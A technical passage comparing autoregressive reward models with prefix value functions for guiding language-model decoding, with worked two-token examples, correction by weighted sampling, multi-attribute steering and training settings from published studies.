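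Preference training doesn't find the ARM that makes the product rule exact, because the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses doesn't include the base model. With enough data on the four responses, the loss has a single minimum at $\beta_r = 1$, where A has a probability of 10/18. The ARM that makes the product rule exact guides single tokens well here, but it fits the labels on complete responses badly. It gives the four responses total probabilities of 0.03, 0.28, 0.34 and 0.34, so it predicts that people prefer Ad to Bc only 45% of the time, when the true rate is 9/13, or 69%. More preference data would push training further away from this ARM.

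DPO's log-ratio does give exact token rewards for its reference model, but by then the developer has trained the steered model itself.

Rashid and colleagues instead train a reward model on partial responses. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length and give each opening the label of its full response. With unlimited data, the difference between two openings' rewards reflects how likely the first is to become the preferred response. The reward therefore takes later tokens into account, but it does so using continuations in the preference data, which another model may have written. They also prove that the resulting next-token distribution is proportional to a ratio of two different KL-regularized optima, one for openings of length $i$ and one for length $i-1$. The distribution does not come from a single optimum over whole responses, which they accept in exchange for a rule that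 a program can compute.

**Transferability.** The exact ARM depends on the base model because its definition includes $\pi_{\text{base}}$. In the table below, the rewards and first-token probabilities are the same as in the example, and only the base model's continuation after A changes.

| Base probability of d after A | $\Lambda$ after A | $\Lambda$ after B | Optimum's probability of A | Product rule's probability of A |
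|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The preference-trained ARM is exactly right for the base model in the middle row, which treats all continuations alike. It overrates A for the base model that seldom writes d and underrates A for the one that usually does. An ARM fitted to the first base model would give A 0.31 in all three rows, which is correct in the first row but further off than the preference-trained ARM in the other two.

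A single autoregressive reward model (ARM) can move the text of many base models toward an attribute, but it can't be both independent of the base model and exact for each one. This problem may be worst in weak-to-strong guidance, where the next-token probabilities of the ARM and the base model differ most.

When there are several attributes, each with an ARM $\pi_i$ and a weight $\alpha_i$, the lookahead factor is the base model's average of the product $\prod_i \pi_i(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t})^{\alpha_i/\beta}$, which generally differs from the product of the attributes' separate averages. Suppose half of an opening's continuations score near 1 on helpfulness and near 0 on harmlessness, and the other half the reverse. Each attribute averages about 1/2, so the product of the averages is about 1/4, but the true factor is close to 0 because no continuation scores well on both. Correcting each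 ARM separately therefore doesn't correct the combination, and the right correction changes with the user's weights.

### Measurements on real language models

The same error appears wherever a program normalizes one token at a time but the goal concerns the whole text. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) discusses an older, related problem called label bias, in which models that label a sequence from left to right, with access to only part of the input, favor choices that leave little uncertainty about the next step. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example without a reward model, in which a language model writes three binary digits at random and a constraint requires exactly one 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of 1/3. A program that only blocks digits that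 would make the constraint impossible to meet produces 100 half the time, because it ignores that a leading 1 leaves one valid ending and a leading 0 leaves two.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the effect on a product of two language models. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and generated 200 completions by multiplying the next-token probabilities. They scored each completion with both the token-by-token product and the product of the two whole-string probabilities. The token-by-token version put too much weight on "a great guy." and too little on "Carl Sagan." Both prompts make "a" a likely next word, but they agree on few endings after it, so the lookahead factor for "a" is small.

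As a check, they compared both scores with GPT-2's probabilities after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-string product and 0.090 for the token-by-token one. The 0.958 may be partly due to strings that GPT-2 finds likely after any of the three prompts, and the test covers one pair of prompts on a small, old model. Even so, the gap is very large for completions of only a few words.

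The gap between the product rule's distribution and the optimum can grow with the length of the text. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar gap in top-k and top-p sampling, which delete unlikely tokens at each step and renormalize what is left. It proves that for some language models, the KL divergence between this procedure and one that renormalizes only once, over whole strings, grows in proportion to the maximum length. The same can happen with an ARM. If a response consisted of 50 independent copies of the two-token example, the optimum's divergence from the product rule's distribution would be 50 times as large, rising from about 0.12 to about 6.1.

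But a more exact sampler doesn't necessarily produce better text. Gareev and colleagues generated up to 512 tokens with Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using an approximate sampler for the whole-string version. In most settings, that version scored lower than the token-by-token version on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text. The token-by-token version also produced longer and less repetitive text. They conclude that the distortion from sampling one token at a time is part of what makes the usual sampling methods work.

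ARMs' bias toward short text is a specific reason to expect something similar. The exact optimum for an ARM's reward includes this bias in full, while the product rule removes much of it by renormalizing at each step. Sampling from the exact optimum therefore also reproduces any error in how the reward scores length. Suppose the base model and the ARM both give the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.1 and a single other token 0.9, and the lookahead factor after that other token is 0.01. The probability of stopping is then 1.2% under the product rule and 55% under the exact rule.

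Some evidence also suggests that the missing factor doesn't ruin the method. Xu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model steered by the product rule with a DPO-trained one on 300 HH-RLHF prompts. GPT-4 preferred the steered model's answers in 48% of cases and the DPO-trained model's in 45%. DPO's loss accounts for the base model, so if the product rule caused a large error, the steered model should have done worse. However, the test can't isolate the factor's effect, because the two methods also differ in their loss and settings, and both learn imperfectly.

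### Correcting the product rule with weighted samples

Sequential Monte Carlo is a way to keep the product rule and correct for its error. The program writes several responses to the same prompt in parallel. Each one picks its tokens by the product rule and carries a weight, which the program multiplies at every step by the sum

$$Z_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \pi_r(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

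The product rule already computes this sum to renormalize, so the weights take almost no extra computation. When a few responses hold most of the total weight, the program duplicates heavy ones, drops light ones and evens out the weights. At the end, it draws one response with probability proportional to its weight. As the number of parallel responses grows, the result converges to the exact optimum. In the two-token example, $Z_2$ is 0.18 after A and 0.5 after B, so weighting lowers the probability of A from the product rule's 56% to 31%.

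Chan and colleagues tested this on products of two prompts for the same model, using models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and tasks with checkable answers. On sorting words alphabetically with Phi-4, the token-by-token product put 26.2% of its probability on correct answers, no more than the better prompt achieved alone. With ten parallel responses and weights, the figure was 28.5%, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Across tasks, accuracy under the product tended to rise with the first few parallel responses and level off at about ten. The method isn't reliably better than choosing the better prompt. On grade-school math with Qwen, the weighted product scored 77.2% and the better prompt 84.8%. They did not test open-ended writing, which ARMs are mostly used to steer.

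The extra computation was moderate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 0.33 seconds to write a short JSON object with one prompt, 1.93 seconds with the token-by-token product, 4.62 seconds with ten weighted responses and 19.54 seconds with 75 weighted responses. In a related test that used the smaller of the two probabilities instead of their product, switching off the duplicating and dropping made almost no difference. A developer could therefore try a simple version first, generating ten complete responses with the product rule and drawing one according to the weights.

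Steering with an ARM is probably harder to correct than these tasks. Chan and colleagues raised each of the two probabilities to the power 1/2, whereas an ARM at $\beta = 1$ multiplies full probabilities, which makes the weights more uneven. Responses are also longer than a sorted list. The number of samples that simple weighting needs grows exponentially with the divergence between the target and the sampler, so a divergence of 6.1, as in the chain of 50 copies, requires about 450 responses. Because each $Z_t$ is at most 1, extra tokens can only lower a response's weight. If $Z_t$ averages around 0.5, making a response 20 tokens longer divides its weight by about a million, so the program will nearly always return a short one.

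The weights are still useful for checking how far the product rule is from the optimum for the ARM's reward. The square of their sum, divided by the sum of their squares, gives an effective number of responses. If ten responses to one prompt count as about eight, as they would on average in the two-token example, the product rule is fairly close. If they count as one or two, it is far off, and the first thing to check is whether the heaviest and lightest responses differ in length. If length doesn't explain the gap and a handful of samples can't close it, the remaining option is to train a model that predicts the lookahead factor, which is a kind of prefix value function.

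## Choosing between an autoregressive reward model and a prefix value function

A prefix value function predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. It has two versions, which average over the possible endings differently and give different next-token probabilities.

### Two ways to average over the endings

The soft value is the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward over completions by the base model:

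$$V_{\text{soft}}(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

It makes next-token sampling exact. The optimum's probability for a token is the base model's probability times the exponential of the soft value after that token, renormalized. In the two-token example at $\beta = 1$, the soft value is log(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9) = log 1.8 after A and log 4 after B, so the probability of A is

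$$\frac{0.5 \times 1.8}{0.5 \times 1.8 + 0.5 \times 4} = 0.31$$

which is the correct figure. If the reward comes from an ARM, the soft value equals the ARM's token rewards so far, summed and divided by $\beta$, plus $\log \Lambda$. Sampling with it amounts to the product rule with the lookahead factor restored.

The best-known value functions for language models predict the plain expected reward instead:

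$$V_{\text{exp}}(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) and *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) both multiply the base model's next-token probabilities by $\exp(V_{\text{exp}}/\beta)$. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, for a single token, this rule is the unique best trade-off between the expected reward gained by changing the next-token distribution and the KL divergence of that distribution from the base model's. They also note that this problem is more restrictive than the one for whole responses. The rule is optimal when only one token is steered and the base model finishes the response alone. In use, the steering continues, so the rule undervalues openings that later steering could turn into good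 responses.

Han and colleagues present the same rule as the solution of the KL-regularized problem. For whole responses, the two-token example shows that this is not true in general. The expected reward is 0.22 after A and 1.39 after B, which gives A a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.31. The error is small at $\beta = 1$, but it grows quickly as the steering gets stronger:

| Probability of A | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
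|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value (exact) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Expected reward | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| Product rule with an ARM ($\beta_r = 1$) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

At $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy nearly always generates the excellent response Ad once it has started with A, so A is the better opening. The expected reward, however, averages over completions from the base model, which generates d only 10% of the time. $V_{\text{soft}}$ exceeds $V_{\text{exp}}/\beta$ by approximately the variance of the reward among the completions divided by $2\beta^2$. The expected reward is therefore a good guide when the steering is weak or the completions have similar rewards.

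Strong steering is realistic. Xu and colleagues trained their HH-RLHF model at $\beta_r = 0.05$ and applied its probabilities with an exponent of 1, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.05$ on the scale of the Bradley-Terry reward. The ARM's advantage in the last column is partly luck, since its token rewards ignore the base model. At the same total strength as in the last column, an ARM trained at $\beta_r = 0.2$ and used with an exponent of 1 gives A a probability of 0.97.

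The expected reward has the practical advantage of not depending on $\beta$, so a user can change the steering strength by rescaling one set of predictions. A soft value holds for a single $\beta$, and rescaling it doesn't give the soft value for another. In the example, the soft value ranks B above A at $\beta = 1$ but A above B at $\beta = 0.2$.

### Training data and the choice of base model

Training an ARM on existing preference pairs took Xu and colleagues 12,162 seconds, about 4% longer than training a trajectory-level reward model of nearly the same size on the same data. Developers usually need a trajectory-level reward model before they can train a value function. They then sample responses to many prompts from the base model, score them with the reward model, and train the value function on the scores.

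The simplest training method gives every prefix of a response the final reward of that response as its target. Mudgal and colleagues call this CD-FUDGE, after an earlier method for steering text with a classifier. The reward from a single ending is a noisy target, but a model that minimizes squared error over many endings learns their average, which is the expected reward. Their alternative, CD-Q, trains the model on its own predictions one token later, averaged using the base model's next-token probabilities. This works because the value of a prefix equals the same weighted average of the values one token later. The actual reward is the target only for finished responses. CD-Q can learn from stored responses that another model wrote, though it needs the base model's next-token probabilities during training. Han and colleagues use TD($\lambda$), a standard reinforcement-learning method that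 blends later predictions with the final reward.

These methods need a lot of data. Han and colleagues tested their value models on held-out partial answers by comparing each prediction with the average reward of ten generated completions. Raising the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples cut the mean squared error from 0.852 to 0.676 and raised the average reward of the steered text from 0.287 to 0.411. The improvement had not leveled off at 96,000. A developer can run the same test on any value function before using it to steer text.

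A prefix value function can learn from scored completions, which is an advantage when a program can compute the attribute and nobody has labeled preferences for it. Han and colleagues trained one value model on a function of response length and another on whether GPT-3.5 had successfully called a home-search tool. The second model used 8,000 queries and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. It raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 17.4% to 27.9% without an example in the prompt, and from 62.8% to 84.5% with one. A developer could also sort scored responses into pairs and train an ARM on them, but this would discard how much the scores differed.

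In principle, each new base model needs its own value function, but Mudgal and colleagues found that a value model trained for one base model still helped on another without further training. Reusing either a value function or an ARM on a new model introduces some error, and the only way to measure it is to test on that model.

An ARM must share a token vocabulary with the base model, because the product rule multiplies the two models' probabilities for the same token, unless the developer adds a way to translate between vocabularies. A value function with a single output can score any text, so a difference in tokenizers can be reason enough to choose one. The Pythia models that Han and colleagues used have a different tokenizer from both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. With GPT-3.5, they could access only the five most likely next tokens, which was enough because they scored only those five.

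### Comparing unfinished responses

An ARM scores each token relative to the other tokens that could take its place, while a value function scores the whole prefix. The relative score is enough to choose the next token, but some systems also need to choose between two drafts or decide whether to abandon one, and for that they need a score for the whole prefix.

Summing the ARM's token rewards doesn't solve this. In the two-token example, the ARM's total is log(10/18) = −0.59 for the opening A and log(4/18) = −1.50 for the complete response Bc. The soft values are 0.59 and 1.39, which reverses the ranking. The ARM's total falls with every added token, and even for two drafts of equal length, it partly reflects how predictable the wording is.

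Mudgal and colleagues use the value of a whole prefix in a method between token-by-token steering and best-of-$K$, which generates $K$ complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. In their method, the base model writes $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, the value model scores the resulting prefixes, and the program keeps the best one and repeats. This matched the reward of best-of-$K$ with a $K$ up to ten times smaller. Users can also start reading after $M$ tokens, while best-of-$K$ has to finish all its responses first.

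Wang, Zhou and colleagues apply block-by-block search to long chains of reasoning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces and used it to choose between continuations from DeepSeek models. The search, combined with a final vote weighted by value, made better use of additional computation than best-of-$n$ or a simple majority vote. Methods for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, use values in a similar way. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes how sequential Monte Carlo methods estimate the value of each partly finished sample and use it to decide which to keep.

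A value function can also trigger a stop, for example when the predicted safety of a draft falls below a threshold. A fixed threshold makes sense if the reward's absolute level is meaningful, as it is when the reward is the log-probability that a response is safe. A reward trained on preference pairs has an arbitrary level for each prompt, so it is safer to set the threshold on how far the value has dropped since the start of the response.

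### Computation per token

One pass of an ARM gives a reward for every token in the vocabulary. A value function with a single output needs a separate pass for each candidate token, so Han and colleagues score only the base model's $k$ most likely tokens and give all the others the average value of those $k$. If the base model needs $m$ operations per token and the guiding model needs $n$, generating a token takes about $m + kn$ operations with the value function and $m + n$ with an ARM. For a 7-billion-parameter base model and $k = 20$, a 1-billion-parameter value function would raise the computation to almost four times that of the base model alone, while an ARM of the same size would add about 14%.

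The difference in running time can be much smaller than the difference in operation count. Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with ARGS, which runs one evaluation per candidate, as a single-output value function does, and scores ten candidates per token. With 7-billion-parameter base and guide models, GenARM took 7.28 seconds to generate 128 tokens and ARGS took 7.74. The gap was probably so small because a GPU can process the ten candidates as a batch. The ARM's lower operation count would help more on a busy server, where other requests would fill the same batch.

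A value function can also have one output per vocabulary entry. Mudgal and colleagues say their token-by-token method needs one call to the value model per token. Han and colleagues had difficulty training a value model with these outputs, which they attribute to the number of possible tokens. An ARM may avoid some of this difficulty because it starts from a language model that already ranks the whole vocabulary sensibly, whereas a value output has to learn tens of thousands of predictions from rewards for the few tokens that appear in the data.

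### Reward models trained on partial responses

The partial-response reward model of Rashid and colleagues is a third option, which scores whole prefixes but needs only preference pairs. Its loss for openings of length $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{w,\le i}) - r(x, y_{l,\le i})\big)$$

The scores depend on which model wrote the responses in the preference data. If the base model wrote them in the two-token example, a response that starts with A would beat one that starts with B in 0.9 × 1/5 + 0.1 × 9/13 = 25% of comparisons. With enough data, the gap between the scores for A and B would reflect this rate. Steering with these scores at $\beta = 1$ would then give A a probability of 0.25, close to the 0.24 from the expected reward. If another model wrote the responses and followed A with c and d equally often, A's probability would be 0.45.

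The resulting next-token distribution is proportional to the ratio $\pi_i(y_{\le i} \mid x)/\pi_{i-1}(y_{<i} \mid x)$, where $\pi_i$ is the KL-regularized optimum over prefixes of length $i$. These optima come from a single optimum over whole responses only if summing $\pi_i$ over the last token gives $\pi_{i-1}$. The soft value ensures this, but the partial-response loss does not. Rashid and colleagues argue that there is no reason to prefer the optimum for one length over the others.

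When a GPT-2 model summarized 100 Reddit posts, PARGS had an average reward of 2.36 under a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 0.32 for the CD-FUDGE version of Controlled Decoding. GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summaries to those of ARGS in 73% of cases and to those of Controlled Decoding in 75%. On HH-RLHF dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average rewards were −0.88 for PARGS, −0.97 for ARGS and −1.08 for Controlled Decoding. The standard errors are about 0.2, so the rewards barely distinguish the three methods. GPT-4 still favored PARGS, with 49% wins and 11% ties against ARGS and 52% wins and 8% ties against Controlled Decoding. Best-of-10 averaged 0.17 on dialogue, far above all three.

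Training on partial responses adds little work. For summarization, training on a set of partial responses twice the size of the original dataset took about two hours on four GPUs, and a larger set did not improve the results. During generation, PARGS scores ten candidates per token, but its reward model is about 20 times smaller than Llama 2 7B, so this added 47% to the base model's computation. An ARM as large as the base model would add about 100%. The size of the guiding model can therefore affect computation more than the number of passes it makes.

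Expected-reward values can guide decoding well, despite Controlled Decoding's poor results in these tests. Han and colleagues defined values the same way, and GPT-4 preferred their method's responses to DPO's in 55% of HH-RLHF comparisons. The responses were also about as good as best-of-128's, with at most a sixth of the computation. The studies differ in base model, reward model and training method, and any of these could explain the difference in results.

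### One value function per attribute

The expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their expected values, so a developer can train one value function per attribute and let the user set the weights at generation time. Han and colleagues did this for three qualities of a summary: whether its claims come from the source, whether it covers the main ideas, and whether it is concise. With equal weights, their method beat both a model trained by reinforcement learning on the summed reward and a model made by averaging the parameters of three separately trained models. The reinforcement-learning run alternated between the rewards during training and ended up neglecting one.

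Soft values don't add up in this way, for the same reason that the attributes' separate lookahead factors don't multiply to give the correct combined factor. When the weights sum to one, the weighted average of the soft values is never lower than the correct combined value, and it is higher for openings whose endings trade one attribute against another. Using this average for a user who asks for a balance would therefore steer generation toward text that has to sacrifice one attribute later.

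*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) introduces RMOD, which uses separate value functions without asking the user for weights. For each block of text, the base model writes 16 continuations of 16 tokens, and a value function for each attribute scores all of them. RMOD then searches for the weights under which the best achievable trade-off between reward and KL divergence is worst, which puts more weight on attributes that score poorly. It keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value and recomputes the weights for the next block. A parameter controls how far the weights concentrate on the worst attribute.

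The base model was Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and the value functions were trained with the CD-FUDGE loss on 4 or 16 of its responses per prompt. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o rated each response separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the base model's two scores. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, against 57.6% for the same search with equal weights. With about a thousand prompts, the sampling error of each figure is around 1.5 percentage points, so this test gives little evidence that adapting the weights helps. When the reward models were used for scoring, RMOD's worst-case win rate was up to 20% higher than that of the other methods. A DPO model trained on both attributes scored 52.8%, but its KL divergence from the base model was only 0.5, so it may have been steered too weakly.

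RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for the search with fixed weights and 0.32 for the base model. Nearly all the extra time comes from the search. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on RMOD's outputs, and this model scored 57.9% at the base model's speed. On a dataset with up to ten attributes, RMOD outperformed equal weights, but both methods did worse as attributes were added.

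Finding the worst attribute requires comparing scores across attributes, so a developer has to put the rewards on a common scale first. Adding a constant to every harmlessness reward wouldn't change any harmlessness preferences, but it could change which attribute RMOD targets. The summed log-probabilities of two ARMs would be an even worse basis for this comparison because they depend heavily on length and wording.

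*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the user's weights and improves the value functions instead. It trains a small value model for each attribute, then adjusts the base model's distribution using the weighted combination of their outputs. Each round of training is meant to improve the KL-regularized policy. The two-token example shows how such rounds can help. After the first round, steering at $\beta = 1$ makes c and d equally likely after A. The expected reward after A is then 1.10, and subtracting the second token's KL divergence of 0.51 leaves 0.59, which is exactly the soft value log 1.8. Longer responses would need more rounds. The improved values are also specific to one steering strength, and combining them across attributes brings back the problem with soft values.

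Wizwand's benchmark page *Helpfulness on HH-RLHF (test)* lists a helpfulness reward of 2.311 for MAVIS at 7 billion parameters and 2.104 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, with KL divergences of 18.64 and 17.81. At 13 billion parameters, the rewards are 2.542 for MAVIS and 2.452 for PPO, at almost the same divergence of about 24. Value guidance can therefore compete with retraining on a single attribute. For several attributes, Carleton and colleagues report that MAVIS achieves a better Pareto front than either fine-tuning a model per attribute and combining them afterward or training one value model that takes the preference weights as input.

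Neither alternative is a set of separately trained ARMs, and Son and colleagues did not test against GenARM either. Results against DPO don't show which approach is better, because Xu and colleagues used different base models from Han and colleagues, and each group trained its own versions of DPO. A fair test would give an ARM and a value function the same base model, labels and computation, and would count the completions and scoring that the value function needs as part of its computation.

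### Which guide to use

An autoregressive reward model is the natural first choice if preference pairs already exist for each attribute and the base models share a tokenizer, especially for attributes that show in the wording. A value function trained on the base model's own attempts is more likely to work if success depends on how the response ends, as in mathematics or tool use. An automatic check can then supply the rewards.

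An expected-reward value also suits a developer who has one fixed base model and wants users to adjust both the steering strength and the preference weights. The soft value is worth the extra training when the strength and weights are fixed in advance and the steering is strong, because the expected reward can be least accurate then. A developer who has only preference pairs but needs to compare drafts can train on partial responses, preferably ones that the base model wrote.

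A system can also use both kinds of guide. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses an implicit value function, derived from language models' log-probabilities, to steer individual tokens and an explicit one to choose between longer chunks. To divide the work the same way with ARMs, a system would generate several continuations by the product rule and use a value function to pick one every few dozen tokens. The value function then runs once per continuation instead of once per candidate token, and it can reject a continuation whose opening scored well under the ARM but led the base model to write something bad.

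## Training one reward model for each attribute

Developers train separate ARMs one at a time. The runs usually use the same prompts, responses and starting model, so the difference between a helpfulness ARM and a harmlessness ARM comes almost entirely from the labels.

### One pair of responses, several labels

Each training example has a prompt, two responses and one label per attribute. The label records which response is better on that attribute alone, so a response can win on one attribute and lose on another. In *UniARM*, Xie and colleagues report scores for answers to the question "How can I vandalize my classroom?" An answer that lists ways to do it scores 8.31 for helpfulness and −34.50 for harmlessness. A plain refusal scores −5.69 and 15.69. If these two form a pair, the list is the preferred response when training the helpfulness ARM, and the refusal is preferred when training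 the harmlessness ARM. A third answer, which declines but suggests decorating the room or helping to clean it, scores 1.56 and 17.00, so it beats the refusal on both attributes.

PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, the usual dataset for helpfulness and harmlessness, has about 10,000 examples with separate labels for each attribute. Its safety criteria cover more than ten kinds of harm, including insults, crime, emotional harm and privacy violations. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits it randomly into 8,000 pairs for training, 500 for validation and 1,500 for testing.

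HH-RLHF needs an extra step because each of its roughly 160,000 pairs is labeled for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and none is labeled for humor. In the helpfulness part, crowd workers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose the more helpful reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, so a developer who uses these choices directly should check which of the two stored responses is safer. Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues instead use three open reward models to score every response for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and the higher-scoring response in each pair becomes the winner for that attribute. Both teams sampled 10,000 examples for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing.

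Adding an attribute this way requires no new human judgments, but the ARM learns the scoring model's mistakes. Both teams also grade the steered text with open reward models, and if the same model labels the data and grades the text, its mistakes won't show up in the results. Turning scores into labels also discards how close the two responses were. Many pairs probably contain no joke in either response, so the humor label may depend on a tiny difference in score. Dropping the pairs with the smallest gaps would remove mostly noise.

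### The starting model

Each ARM starts as a pretrained language model that shares the base model's vocabulary. Each token ID must stand for the same string in both models, so equal vocabulary sizes aren't enough.

The simplest starting model for an ARM is one from the same family as the model it will steer. Xu and colleagues train ARMs from Alpaca-7B and use them to steer Alpaca models of 7 and 65 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues start from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA to steer a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and Xie and colleagues start from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 to steer the 13-billion-parameter version. All of these starting models can already follow instructions, which helps because an ARM's rewards begin as the starting model's log-probabilities.

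Most of these runs use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Xie and colleagues count 18.87 million trainable parameters for three 7-billion-parameter ARMs, or 6.29 million per attribute. Each set is less than 0.1% of the model's size and takes about 13 megabytes in 16-bit precision. Several ARMs can therefore share one copy of the starting model in memory, although each still needs its own pass during generation.

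### The loss for one pair

For a single pair, the ARM loss depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the two summed log-probabilities:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\beta_r \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

Suppose the ARM gives the winner a log-probability of −40 and the loser −50, so that $\Delta = 10$.

| | $\beta_r = 0.5$ | $\beta_r = 0.01$ |
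|---|---|---|
| $\beta_r \Delta$ | 5 | 0.1 |
| Predicted chance that people prefer the winner | 99.3% | 52.5% |
| Loss | 0.007 | 0.644 |
| Gap needed to predict 90% | 4.4 | 220 |

At $\beta_r = 0.5$, this pair has almost no further effect on training. At 0.01, the same gap indicates almost no preference, and a prediction of 90% would need a gap of 220. If both responses are 100 tokens long, the winner's average log-probability per token would have to be 2.2 higher than the loser's, which makes its tokens about nine times as likely on average. A small training scale therefore requires the ARM to move much further from its starting model. Wider gaps also steer generation more strongly at a given weight, so ARMs with different training scales need different weights during generation.

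The scale also affects which pairs influence training most. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of $\beta_r$ times the probability that the ARM assigns to the wrong ranking. If the two log-probabilities above were swapped, so that the ARM ranked the pair incorrectly, this gradient would be 148 times as large at $\beta_r = 0.5$ but only 1.1 times as large at 0.01. A large scale therefore concentrates training on pairs the ARM ranks incorrectly, while a small one keeps widening the gap for nearly all pairs, by an amount that depends largely on the learning rate and the number of steps.

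For this reason, the loss is a poor measure of progress when $\beta_r$ is small. At $\beta_r = 0.001$, even a gap of 100 leaves the loss at 0.644, only slightly below the 0.693 for a gap of zero. The average gap and the share of held-out pairs that the ARM ranks correctly are more informative.

A wrong sign in the loss can ruin a training run without causing an error. Lin and colleagues define the label as 1 when the first response is better, but with that label, the loss they print would lower the better response's probability. Xie and colleagues use the same formula but label this case 0, which makes it correct.

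The mask determines which tokens count toward the summed log-probability. *InSPO* (2025), a method for preference training, sets the log-probabilities of masked tokens to zero before summing. For an ARM, the mask should cover the prompt and the padding but not the end-of-sequence token. Many setups use the same token for padding and for the end of a response, so masking every occurrence of that token removes both. The ARM then never learns when a response should stop, but it still changes the probability of stopping during generation.

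### Reported settings and cost

The published training scales differ by a factor of 500:

| Source | Starting model | Data | Attributes | $\beta_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | HH-RLHF | overall preference | 0.05 |
| Xu and colleagues | Tulu 2 7B | UltraFeedback | overall preference | 0.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | helpfulness | 0.5 |
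| Xu and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | harmlessness | 0.01 |
| Lin and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.01 |
| Lin and colleagues | TinyLLaMA 1.1B | HH-RLHF | helpfulness, harmlessness, humor | 0.001 |
| Xie and colleagues | Tulu 2 7B | HH-RLHF | helpfulness, harmlessness, humor | 0.01 |

The run on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences, trains all the weights for three epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. All other runs use LoRA for one epoch with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Lin et al. and Xie et al. apply LoRA with a rank of 8 to the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers. They use a batch size of 32, so one epoch over 8,000 pairs takes 250 updates.

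Lin and colleagues trained their own version of GenARM as a baseline, with a scale of 0.01 for both attributes. Their helpfulness ARM therefore needed a gap 50 times as large as the original ARM did for the same confidence in a label. This doesn't make it worse, but it means their GenARM results can't show how the original pair of ARMs would have performed. Anyone building a system should choose the scale for each attribute separately on validation data.

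Training an ARM on HH-RLHF took Xu and colleagues 12,162 seconds, compared with 11,722 for the trajectory-level reward model. The ARM has 6.74 billion parameters and the other model 6.61 billion, a difference of about 2% (the paper reports 1%). The ARM is larger because its output layer returns a score for each of 32,000 tokens instead of a single number.

At this rate, training ARMs for three attributes in sequence would take about ten hours, but the runs can also be done in parallel. With 8,000 pairs of similar length, a run would take roughly 15 minutes, so it is practical to try several values of $\beta_r$. Adding a fourth attribute requires one more run and no changes to the other three ARMs.

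### When the reward follows length

The training scale $\beta_r$ determines how strongly an untrained ARM's bias toward short responses affects the first updates. Suppose the preferred response is 50 tokens longer than the other and every token has a log-probability of −1. The log-probability gap between the preferred response and the other then starts at −50. The loss is 25 at $\beta_r = 0.5$ and 0.97 at $\beta_r = 0.01$. With the larger scale, such pairs dominate the early updates, which then mostly make long text more likely.

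Recent preference-training methods often divide the reward by the response's length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a language model's technical report, averages DPO's log-ratio over the tokens because a gap between summed rewards partly reflects length rather than quality. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) multiplies each reward by the pair's average length divided by the response's own length. This has a similar effect but keeps the rewards of a pair on a comparable scale.

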